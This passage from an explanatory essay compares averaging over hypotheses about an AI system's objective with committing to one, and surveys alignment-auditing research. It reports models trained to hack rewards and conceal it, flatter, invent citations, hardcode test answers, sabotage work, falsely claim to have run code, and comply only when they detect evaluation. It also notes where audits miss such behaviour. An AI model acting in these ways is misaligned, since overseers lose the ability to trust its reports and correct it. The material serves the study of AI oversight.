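# Averaging over plausible hypotheses and human oversight of AI behavior

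## What averaging and committing mean for an overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. One of the paper's examples is a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses that clinicians reach with a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An overseer, in this sense, is any person or body that must foresee, judge and if necessary stop what an AI system does.

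Overseers rarely know a system's objective, which is whatever its behavior is in effect directed at, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A record of past behavior often fits several objectives. An overseer can consider all the plausible ones, give each a weight, and predict with the weighted average. Or the overseer can settle on one, state it openly, and let other people try to refute it. Averaging usually gives better predictions, but a single stated objective is easier to inspect and to recognize as wrong.

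### A refund assistant and its three possible objectives

Suppose an AI assistant handles refund requests for an online shop whose written policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. So far, nearly every request has come within the 30 days, and the assistant has granted those requests promptly. This record fits an assistant that follows the policy, one that tries to please customers, and one that closes tickets as fast as it can equally well, because quickly refunding an entitled customer serves all three objectives. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Several explanations fit the same observations equally well, and more observations of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

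Each of the three hypotheses is a definite claim that assigns probabilities to what the system will do. Their names are shorthand for patterns of behavior, and nothing here depends on whether the assistant wants anything. The hypotheses make different predictions when a customer asks for a refund on day 45. An assistant that follows the policy would almost always refuse, though it might occasionally misread the date and pay. One that pleases customers would nearly always pay. One that closes tickets fast would pay more often than not, since a refund usually ends a conversation sooner than an argument does. The table gives invented but reasonable probabilities for each hypothesis.

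| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of granting an out-of-policy refund | Weight × probability | Weight after one such grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the written policy | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Please the customer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Close tickets fast | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.415 | 1 |

The weights in the second column are the prior, the overseer's confidence in each hypothesis before the new evidence. Multiplying each weight by the probability beside it and adding up the products gives 0.415. That is the model average, and the method is model averaging: predicting with the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. In symbols, with *y* for the outcome and *E* for the evidence so far,

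$$P(y \mid E) = \sum_i P(y \mid H_i, E)\,P(H_i \mid E).$$

No hypothesis in the table gives 0.415, or anything close to it. The nearest is 0.6.

Hinne, Gronau and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging*, explain the appeal of the method with the example of a late train. A traveler gives probability 0.60 to a slow freight train ahead, 0.25 to a hailstorm and 0.15 to an accident. Each cause implies a different delay. A traveler who plans around the freight train alone has a 0.40 chance of planning around the wrong cause. The traveler cares only about how long to wait, so it makes sense to average over all three. Hinne and colleagues add that averaging is less useful when the aim is to find out which model the evidence supports. An overseer often has that aim, like a railway engineer who needs to know the cause of the delay in order to fix it.

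### Updating the weights

Suppose the assistant grants the refund on day 45. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the weights that the hypotheses carry after the evidence has come in:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}.$$

The term *P(E | H)* is the likelihood, the probability of what happened if the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) summarizes the rule as "unconditional probability × predictive power". For the policy hypothesis, the product is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Dividing by the total, 0.415, gives an updated probability of about 0.06. The customer hypothesis rises to 0.65 and the fast-closing hypothesis to 0.29. The prior odds were 5 to 3 in favor of the policy hypothesis over the customer hypothesis. The grant was 18 times as probable under the customer hypothesis, so the odds are now nearly 11 to 1 in favor of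 that hypothesis.

The forecast moves with the weights. After this one grant, the averaged probability that the assistant will grant the next out-of-policy request is 0.76. Had it refused, the policy hypothesis would have climbed to 0.81 and the forecast would have dropped to 0.17. (Both figures assume that the objective stays the same from one request to the next, and that under each hypothesis the requests are independent.)

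The forecast also depends on the starting weights. If the overseer had initially treated the three hypotheses as equally likely, the first forecast would have been 0.52 instead of 0.415. Hinne and colleagues call this dependence on the prior arguably the main challenge of the method. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes favoring simplicity with a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one then gets far more weight.

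Bayes' rule also can't give weight to a hypothesis that nobody put on the list. If the assistant actually grants refunds to anyone who mentions a lawyer, the weights on the three listed hypotheses will still add up to 1 after every update, and one of them might get close to 1. This is misspecification, the condition in which none of the hypotheses considered is true. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that posterior probability can then concentrate on the model closest to the real process without showing that the model is true. King regards misspecification as normal in scientific discovery, and an overseer of a complicated AI system is probably no better placed.

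### Committing to one hypothesis

A committed hypothesis is a single hypothesis that an overseer adopts for a purpose and states along with its predictions and the evidence that would overturn it. The shop's overseer might write: "The assistant follows the written policy, but grants about one in twenty out-of-policy requests. If it grants four or more of the next twenty, we will withdraw this claim." The test is fair because the assistant would grant that many less than 2% of the time if the claim is true, and almost every time if either rival is true.

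The average is harder to refute. A grant raises it to 0.76, a refusal lowers it to 0.17, and any sequence of grants and refusals changes the weights without refuting it. An overseer can still check whether the whole set of hypotheses predicts badly, and King recommends such checks. But the overseer learns from a failed check only that the set is missing something, not which claim to give up.

A standard statistical objection to picking one model is that it ignores the uncertainty about which model is right. Fragoso and Louzada Neto (2015), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that this can make inferences overconfident and decisions riskier. Hinne and colleagues say that continuing with a single selected model amounts to claiming that its probability is 1. The objection is good against an overseer who picks a favorite hypothesis and forgets the alternatives, but it has less force against commitment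 as defined here, since an overseer can give the policy hypothesis a weight of 0.5 and still adopt it for drafting the monitoring rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes the same distinction between degrees of belief and all-or-nothing acceptance, and reports that many Bayesians think the question of when to accept a hypothesis outright is secondary, or better dropped. Overseers can't always drop it, because someone has to decide whether the assistant stays switched on.

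King sees a similar tension in science, which needs both blended predictions and explicit theories that people can interpret. King suggests that automated scientists combine models to make predictions and search separately for compact laws to test.

How much a committed hypothesis helps people depends partly on what they can work out in their heads. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a system's output on a given input. The idea began with a stricter standard in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which calls a model fully understood if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Nobody can do that with a large language model, and later definitions require only a correct prediction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, a person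 predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one input, its output and an explanation, then predicts what happens when the input changes. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation supports that second kind of prediction. If the assistant explains a day-45 refund by saying that the parcel arrived late, an observer should be able to predict its answer for a parcel that arrived on time.

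*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of both abilities on 1,000 people and gives a case where they matter. A defense attorney whose client has received a computed risk score may want to verify the score and then argue about how much it would shift if some fact about the client were slightly different. The shop's clerk can do something similar with the policy hypothesis by looking at the purchase date. To use the average, the clerk needs three probabilities and three weights, and must revise the weights after every case. That is manageable with three hypotheses, but with three hundred, a computer would have to produce the forecast and the clerk could only read the result.

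### Who is doing the averaging

So far, the overseer has been averaging over hypotheses about the system. A system can also average over hypotheses about what it is meant to do. People easily confuse the two because the arithmetic is the same.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) is an example of averaging by an overseer. Its method infers a posterior over the reward functions (rules that score outcomes) that could explain a language model's behavior. A wide posterior means that many objectives remain consistent with what the model has done. Inferring the posterior does not change how the model behaves.

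Now suppose the assistant is the one in doubt. A customer asks for $100 back on day 45. The assistant gives a weight of 0.6 to the reading that the shop wants its policy applied strictly, which means paying nothing, and 0.4 to the reading that the shop wants to keep its customers, which means paying the full $100. If the assistant chooses the amount with the smallest expected squared error, it pays $40, though neither reading supports paying that amount. Hinne and colleagues describe the same effect in statistics, where an averaged estimate can be unlikely under every model and still minimize expected squared error. Here the average is a payment the customer has received, not just an overseer's forecast. An overseer who considers only the three hypotheses in the table can't explain the payment well, because none of them describes an assistant that hedges between two readings of its instructions.

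In a third arrangement, a machine does the averaging, as in the second, but on the overseer's side, as in the first. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. The predictor can serve as a guardrail, a check that withholds an output or action when predicted harm passes a threshold. The paper's guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action when the gap is too large. Here the predictor is used to assess another system's proposed action, not to combine several readings of a task into an action of its own.

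### What the overseer needs

Whether averaging is useful depends on what the overseer needs it for. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The choice between averaging and committing mostly affects the overseer's knowledge. Overseers need that knowledge for at least four purposes, and the refund example favors averaging for some and committing for others.

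An overseer can use the average to forecast behavior. Given the weights, 0.415 is the right probability that the assistant will grant the next out-of-policy request. But if a thousand such requests are coming and the objective stays fixed, the assistant will grant roughly 50, 600 or 900 of them, depending on which hypothesis is true, so a budget based on 415 will be wrong in every case.

Averaging can hide evidence that an overseer has misjudged the system. The written policy already marks a day-45 refund as a mistake, but it is harder to tell whether the mistake is a slip or a sign of such a misjudgment. Under the policy hypothesis, two such refunds in a row have a probability of 1 in 400, which should concern the overseer. The average gives the same pair a probability of about 0.32, so an alarm triggered by improbable events would not go off.

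Averaging can also change whether an overseer intervenes. Suppose an improper refund costs the shop $100, and a human check that would stop it costs $10. Averaging over the hypotheses gives an expected loss of $41.50, so the check is worth paying for. An overseer who relied on the policy hypothesis alone would expect to lose $5 and skip the check. But the overseer can't tell from the average what to repair. An assistant that pleases customers may need different training, while one that hurries may only need the shop to stop measuring how fast it closes tickets.

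The last need is assigning responsibility. Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, knowledge and self-control as together sufficient for moral responsibility. They do not require perfect knowledge, so being unsure does not excuse an overseer who acted on an average. But when Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. A committed hypothesis at least has someone who adopted it and said what would prove it wrong, whereas it is less clear what anyone has vouched for with the average of 0.415.

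An overseer therefore has to consider forecasting, spotting errors, intervening and assigning responsibility separately, and ask whether averaging helps or harms each one.

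## Find the candidate objectives and weigh them

The overseer of the refund assistant began with three objectives, but somebody had to think of them, and the record of ordinary refunds gave no reason to prefer one over another. Finding candidate objectives and weighing them are both problems in inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from behavior to the rewards that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer writes down a reward and trains a system to earn as much of it as possible.

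### Why behavior seldom singles out one objective

Inferring a reward from behavior requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this a behavioral model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest model assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. Others allow mistakes but assume that the agent makes worse ones less often. The analyst then looks for rewards that would have produced the observed behavior under the chosen model. There may be infinitely many, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already noticed this problem when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

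Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a reward-maximizing agent does, so an overseer doesn't need to tell the original reward from the doubled one. Ambiguity is dangerous when two rewards lead to the same actions everywhere the overseer has looked but to different actions somewhere else. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) found that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data, whether demonstrations or comparisons between pairs of behaviors.

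For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin in the video game CoinRun. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, as skillfully as before.

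As with the refunds inside the 30 days, ten thousand runs on the training levels would leave an overseer's weights on the two objectives at their prior values. The overseer would learn more from a single level with the coin halfway along than from all of those runs.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The goal in training had always been both yellow and a diagonal line, and an overseer could reasonably have given color and shape equal weight.

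These experiments suggest that an overseer can list candidate objectives by starting with the reward the designers intended and adding whatever coincided with it in training. Langosco and colleagues expect trained systems to settle on substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended reward because they depend on simpler features or provide reward more often. The overseer could use that expectation to set the prior. The list could always be longer, though. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and the researchers needed further experiments to favor "move right" over "move to the wall."

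The next step is to find situations in which the candidates disagree. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the substitute goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute is also best for the true goal. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average score. A policy that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most α on average, so training can stop with that policy if α is no larger than ε.

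Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An overseer can similarly test a system on the inputs where the weighted hypotheses differ most, which for the refund assistant are the requests on day 45. Changing the agent's circumstances can also help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two agents with the same reward whose actions have different consequences, or who discount the future at different rates. It proves that if the two situations differ enough, far fewer rewards will fit both agents' behavior.

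All of this assumes that the system behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops that assumption. Two hypotheses are behaviorally equivalent under a test if they give the same probabilities to everything the test can record. If a system can detect cues that it is being evaluated, the hypothesis that it complies only when those cues are present is equivalent, under the test, to the hypothesis that it always complies. A passed test then supports both equally. A failed test still counts against every hypothesis that predicted a pass. As a small example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to comply under explicit signs of evaluation.

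### Weighing a whole family of rewards

An overseer who can't identify a single reward can still weigh the candidates. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives each reward in a family a prior weight and updates the weights with Bayes' rule. *The Alignment Auditor* applies this method to language models.

The researchers first made models whose objective they knew. They trained small language models, such as the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then gave the same prompts to the original and detoxified models. Each prompt yielded a pair of continuations, each about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The detoxified model's text is labeled *o⁺* and the original model's text *o⁻*. The audit has to use these pairs to recover a reward that explains why training moved the model from *o⁻* to *o⁺*.

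Every candidate reward is linear. A frozen encoder, taken from the language model itself, turns a text *o* into a long list of numbers φ(*o*). A reward is a list of weights θ, one for each number, and the score of a text is the weighted sum:

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o).$$

The likelihood comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn a difference in scores into the probability of a preference:

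$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[R_\theta(o^+) - R_\theta(o^-)]\big).$$

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function and α is a fixed scale. If the two texts score the same, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.5. If the first scores 2 higher after scaling, the probability is 0.88. Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs gives the likelihood of the dataset under one θ.

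The prior is a bell curve centered on zero for each weight, so no feature starts out more important than any other. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior here, so the researchers used variational inference. They approximated the posterior with one independent bell curve per weight, then adjusted the centers and widths to match the true posterior as closely as possible. They split the pairs into five equal parts and processed one part per round, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. To measure how much ambiguity remained, they tracked the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It falls as the posterior narrows, and a rise would be a sign of conflicting evidence or a misspecified reward.

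The method also splits the uncertainty of each prediction into two kinds:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid o,D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y\mid o,\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(\theta;\,y\mid o,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the preference label *y* is. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the overseer knew the right reward. Epistemic uncertainty comes from disagreement among the plausible rewards. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. If both give probability 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty of one bit is all aleatoric. If one gives 0 and the other gives 1, the average and the total are unchanged, but the uncertainty is all epistemic. The overseer could then settle the question by finding out which hypothesis is true, but needs the split between the two kinds of uncertainty to see this.

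### What the audit found

On the toxicity task, the posterior for Llama-3.2-1B narrowed in every round, and its predictions improved. The log-determinant was -196 when inference was done in a single round and -897 with five rounds. Epistemic uncertainty about single texts was also nearly half as large with five rounds, at 0.068 compared with 0.127. However, the share of pairs that the inferred reward ranked correctly did not improve. It was 0.760 with one round and 0.752 with five.

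Another experiment gives the best evidence for keeping the whole posterior instead of one estimate. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested how well different signals could pick out the resulting texts. Each signal's score was how often it would rank an altered text above a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A toxicity classifier scored about 0.55 to 0.58, and the posterior's average reward scored 0.63 to 0.70. The variance of the reward across the posterior scored 0.86 to 0.88, which means that most of the useful information was in the disagreement between rewards, which the average leaves out.

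The researchers then trained the original model with the average, the center of the posterior, as the reward. With the average from round one, the model learned to hack the reward by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. With those from rounds two to five, training went much as it did with the true reward, and toxicity fell by a similar amount. An average over many poorly determined rewards can evidently contain errors large enough for training to exploit. Ensembles of reward models also address this problem.

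A second task was helpfulness, where an existing model's helpfulness scores stood in for the true reward. The posterior again narrowed over the rounds. The inferred reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly with the one-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one. Both results are well above chance, but the larger model was barely more accurate, and its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies slightly less well.

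### What a narrow posterior proves

The drop from -196 to -897 is smaller than it looks, because the log-determinant adds up a contribution from every weight and can fall a long way while each bell curve changes little. Llama-3.2-1B represents text internally with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, a gap of 701 makes the average bell curve only about 16% narrower. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the evidence came in one batch or five, so the gap must come from a difference in how much data went in, or from the approximation and how long the researchers ran it. Approximations with independent bell curves tend to be too narrow when the weights are correlated, so an audit that measures ambiguity by width would tend to underestimate it.

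*The Alignment Auditor* also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's inferred reward and the text's distance from the training data, and takes this as a sign that the method recognizes inputs on which its answer can't be trusted. But the arithmetic almost guarantees a high correlation. With a linear reward and independent bell curves, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \phi_j(o)^2,$$

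where σ*ⱼ* is the width of the *j*-th bell curve. The researchers had standardized the features so that their training average was zero. The sum therefore tends to grow as a text moves away from the training data, whatever the true reward is. This makes the variance a handy alarm for unfamiliar texts. It would ring just as reliably around a reward that was completely wrong.

A more basic limit is misspecification. Every candidate was a weighted sum of the same frozen features. If the model's real objective depends on interactions between features, or on something the encoder doesn't represent, the posterior will still narrow around the best linear substitute. The Bradley-Terry likelihood can also be wrong. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which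 no single score can represent. Skalse and Abate raise the same worry about behavioral models generally, because a small error in the assumed link between reward and behavior might lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

The researchers could tell that rounds two to five had gone well because they could compare the results with the true reward. An overseer of a deployed system doesn't have the true reward, and often wouldn't have a clean "before" model to pair with the "after" model. Anything the two models already had in common would also barely show up in the differences between their texts. The experiment shows that the method can recover a reward close enough to train on when the target is simple and the evidence is plentiful, but not that a narrow posterior over an unknown system's objective is correct.

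The reward used for training was itself an average of many linear rewards. Such an average is also linear, so it belongs to the same family, and an overseer could adopt it as a committed hypothesis. In the refund example, by contrast, no hypothesis gave the averaged forecast of 0.415. The averaged reward would be hard for people to inspect, though, because it is a long list of weights on unnamed features. *IR$^3$* (2026) tries to deal with this by reconstructing a single explicit reward network and then using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to find the parts responsible for reward hacking.

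Frauen and colleagues suggest another use for the ambiguity, in which developers could find all the rewards consistent with the behavior and bound the probability of harm across them. For the refund assistant, the probability of an out-of-policy refund would be between 0.05 and 0.9. That range is too wide to plan a budget around, but it doesn't depend on the prior weights, and it immediately shows how little the overseer knows.

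### Searching for one stated answer

Auditors can also look for an objective they can state in a sentence. Researchers test this ability by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game with a model trained to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing it beforehand, and three found it.

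People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced them with AI agents that could play it repeatedly. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Even so, a single agent solved the game only 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

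Pooling helped a great deal. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer process brought their findings together, the success rate rose to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The gain came from combining findings, which is different from averaging answers. If one investigator in eight has found the hidden objective, an average gives that objective about an eighth of the weight, while a pooled investigation can check the claim and adopt it. (Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may flatter them.)

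In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of targets. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten predictions. It succeeded if any was right, so the test is more lenient than one that requires a single answer. The table shows how often it succeeded with different additions to ordinary chat.

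| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated tool that probes for bad behavior | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

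The tools that helped most needed no access to the model's internals. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% on models that had learned the behavior from example conversations and had received the stronger training, and on those no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

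The agents often found the evidence but missed what it meant. In one case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. An interpretability tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis among so many, since checking one is easy.

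Examining a model's internals works better when the auditor knows where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes audits of two models, each with three planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method found internal features whose most typical contexts explicitly mentioned the planted objective. On average, these features were 5 to 22 times as active on transcripts that showed the objective as on ordinary ones. But the comparison started from transcripts that already showed the objective, and finding such transcripts is a large part of an overseer's job.

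### When an average loses the evidence

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur at more than 97% for each actual saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model.

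The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The other two looked no worse on average than the harmless models, which also misbehaved occasionally in scattered ways. But the agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, and the human found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The average here was over transcripts rather than hypotheses, but it shows how a summary can hide a few decisive observations. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the result probably overstates what the audit can do against a model that hides its aims.

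When models look alike under every prompt an auditor tries, the auditor needs evidence from something other than prompting. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measure how readily a model learns the suspected behavior. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the behavior and trains the model on them, updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the hidden behavior should learn it faster than a comparable model that doesn't. Both models will learn the behavior if the auditor updates too many parameters, and neither will if the auditor updates too few.

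Kane and colleagues first tried ten prompting attacks on five models with planted behaviors and on five controls. The attacks drew out the behavior from both groups at indistinguishable rates, but the limited training distinguished every model from its control. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built from, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviors. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, they compared one known behavior, claiming to have run code it hadn't, with two behaviors that an extensive search had failed to find. Training 5% of the parameters brought out 64% as much of the known behavior as training all of them did, and it didn't bring out either of the other two.

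Like the day-45 request in the refund example, this method can separate two hypotheses about a model even when they predict the same reply to every prompt, because they may predict different speeds of learning. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other auditing tools under realistic conditions, and it did poorly on one planted behavior (leaving tasks half finished) when they had no control model. Each run also needs examples of a particular suspected behavior, so the method can test only objectives already on the list.

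## Average the predictions and measure the gain

With the candidate objectives listed and weighed, the overseer can average their predictions as in the refund example. Write $p_i(y)$ for the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to an outcome $y$, and $w_i$ for its posterior weight. The averaged forecast, which was 0.415 for an out-of-policy refund, is then

$$\bar p(y) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y).$$

Each refund hypothesis came with a fixed probability, but real hypotheses usually leave something open. "The assistant pleases customers" might go with any grant rate from 0.7 to 1. The overseer then has to average over the possible rates within each hypothesis before averaging over the hypotheses. The likelihood used for updating the weights becomes an average too:

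$$P(E \mid H_i) = \int P(E \mid \theta, H_i)\,p(\theta \mid H_i)\,d\theta.$$

Here θ is the unknown rate and *p(θ | Hᵢ)* is the prior on it. Statisticians call the result the marginal likelihood.

### What the log score guarantees

The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.9 for a refund scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the assistant issues it and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if the assistant refuses. A perfect score is zero, and confident mistakes score far below that.

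Suppose the overseer believes the averaged forecast and wonders whether some other forecast *q* would score better. Taking expectations under the average, the difference between the two scores is

$$\sum_y \bar p(y)\ln \bar p(y) - \sum_y \bar p(y)\ln q(y) = \sum_y \bar p(y)\ln\frac{\bar p(y)}{q(y)} = D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log score from forecasting with *q* when outcomes really follow the average. It is never negative. Since ln *x* is at most *x* − 1 for any positive *x*,

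$$-D(\bar p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y \bar p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\bar p(y)} \le \sum_y \bar p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{\bar p(y)} - 1\right) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

So no single hypothesis has a better expected log score than the average. Fragoso and Louzada Neto credit this result to a 1994 paper by David Madigan and Adrian Raftery. The table shows the result for the refund assistant.

| Forecast | Probability of a grant | Expected log score | Shortfall |
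|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.415 | −0.68 | 0 |
| Close tickets fast | 0.6 | −0.75 | 0.07 |
| Follow the written policy | 0.05 | −1.27 | 0.59 |
| Please the customer | 0.9 | −1.39 | 0.71 |

Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, prove the guarantee in a way that also shows what ignorance costs. In the notation used here, their identity is

$$\sum_i w_i\,D(p_i\,\|\,q) = \sum_i w_i\,D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p) + D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

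The left side is the expected loss from using *q* instead of the true hypothesis, whichever that is. Choosing the average as *q* makes the last term zero. The remaining term is the epistemic uncertainty that an auditor measures when plausible rewards disagree. It is 0.35 for the refund assistant, and only finding out which hypothesis is true can reduce it, because it doesn't depend on *q*.

All these expectations use the overseer's own list and weights. If the assistant does follow the policy, the policy hypothesis has an expected score of −0.20 and the average has −0.55. The guarantee therefore gives an overseer who trusts the list and weights a reason to forecast with the average, but it doesn't help if the list omits the true hypothesis.

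A weaker guarantee doesn't require that trust. Suppose the overseer forecasts a long run of requests, updating the weights after each one. The probabilities that the averaged forecasts gave to the actual outcomes multiply to

$$\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(\text{run} \mid H_i),$$

which can't be smaller than any one of its terms. Taking logarithms, the average's total score is at most ln(1/*P(Hᵢ)*) below the total for hypothesis *i*, however long the run is and whatever produced it. With a prior weight of 0.5 on the policy hypothesis, the most the average can lose to it is 0.69, which is negligible over a hundred requests. But if every hypothesis on the list forecasts badly, this only keeps the average from doing much worse than the least bad one.

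### Squared error and the spread of predictions

Squared error gives a guarantee for each single case. Let *y* be 1 if the assistant grants the refund and 0 if it refuses, and write $p_i$ for the probability of a grant under hypothesis *i*. Each hypothesis's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the outcome:

$$p_i - y = (p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - y).$$

Squaring this and taking the weighted sum leaves a cross term, $2(\bar p - y)\sum_i w_i(p_i - \bar p)$. That is zero because the weighted deviations from an average cancel. Rearranging gives

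$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (p_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The average's error equals the weighted mean error of the hypotheses minus the spread of their predictions. If the assistant grants the refund, the mean error is 0.5 × 0.9025 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.486. The spread is 0.144, so the average's error is 0.342.

However, the "please the customer" hypothesis alone has an error of only 0.01. If the assistant refuses, the average's error is 0.172 and the policy hypothesis's is 0.0025. In both cases, the average has a lower error than the typical hypothesis but a much higher error than the best one. This is a problem for the overseer because the best hypothesis is different in each case.

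Clarke and Yao discuss an example that Francis Galton published in 1907, in which about 800 men competed to guess the dressed weight of an ox. Galton argued for using the median of the 787 valid guesses, but the mean was closer. The identity guarantees that the mean's squared error was smaller than the average squared error of the individual guesses, by exactly the variance of those guesses. It doesn't guarantee that the mean was closer than every individual guess.

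### How large the gains have been

The best-known medical example uses a Mayo Clinic trial of a drug for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The trial ran from 1974 to 1984 with 312 patients. Statisticians wanted to predict survival from the treatment and 14 patient characteristics. The most probable model had only 17% of the posterior probability, and a model that earlier researchers had chosen by hand had 5%.

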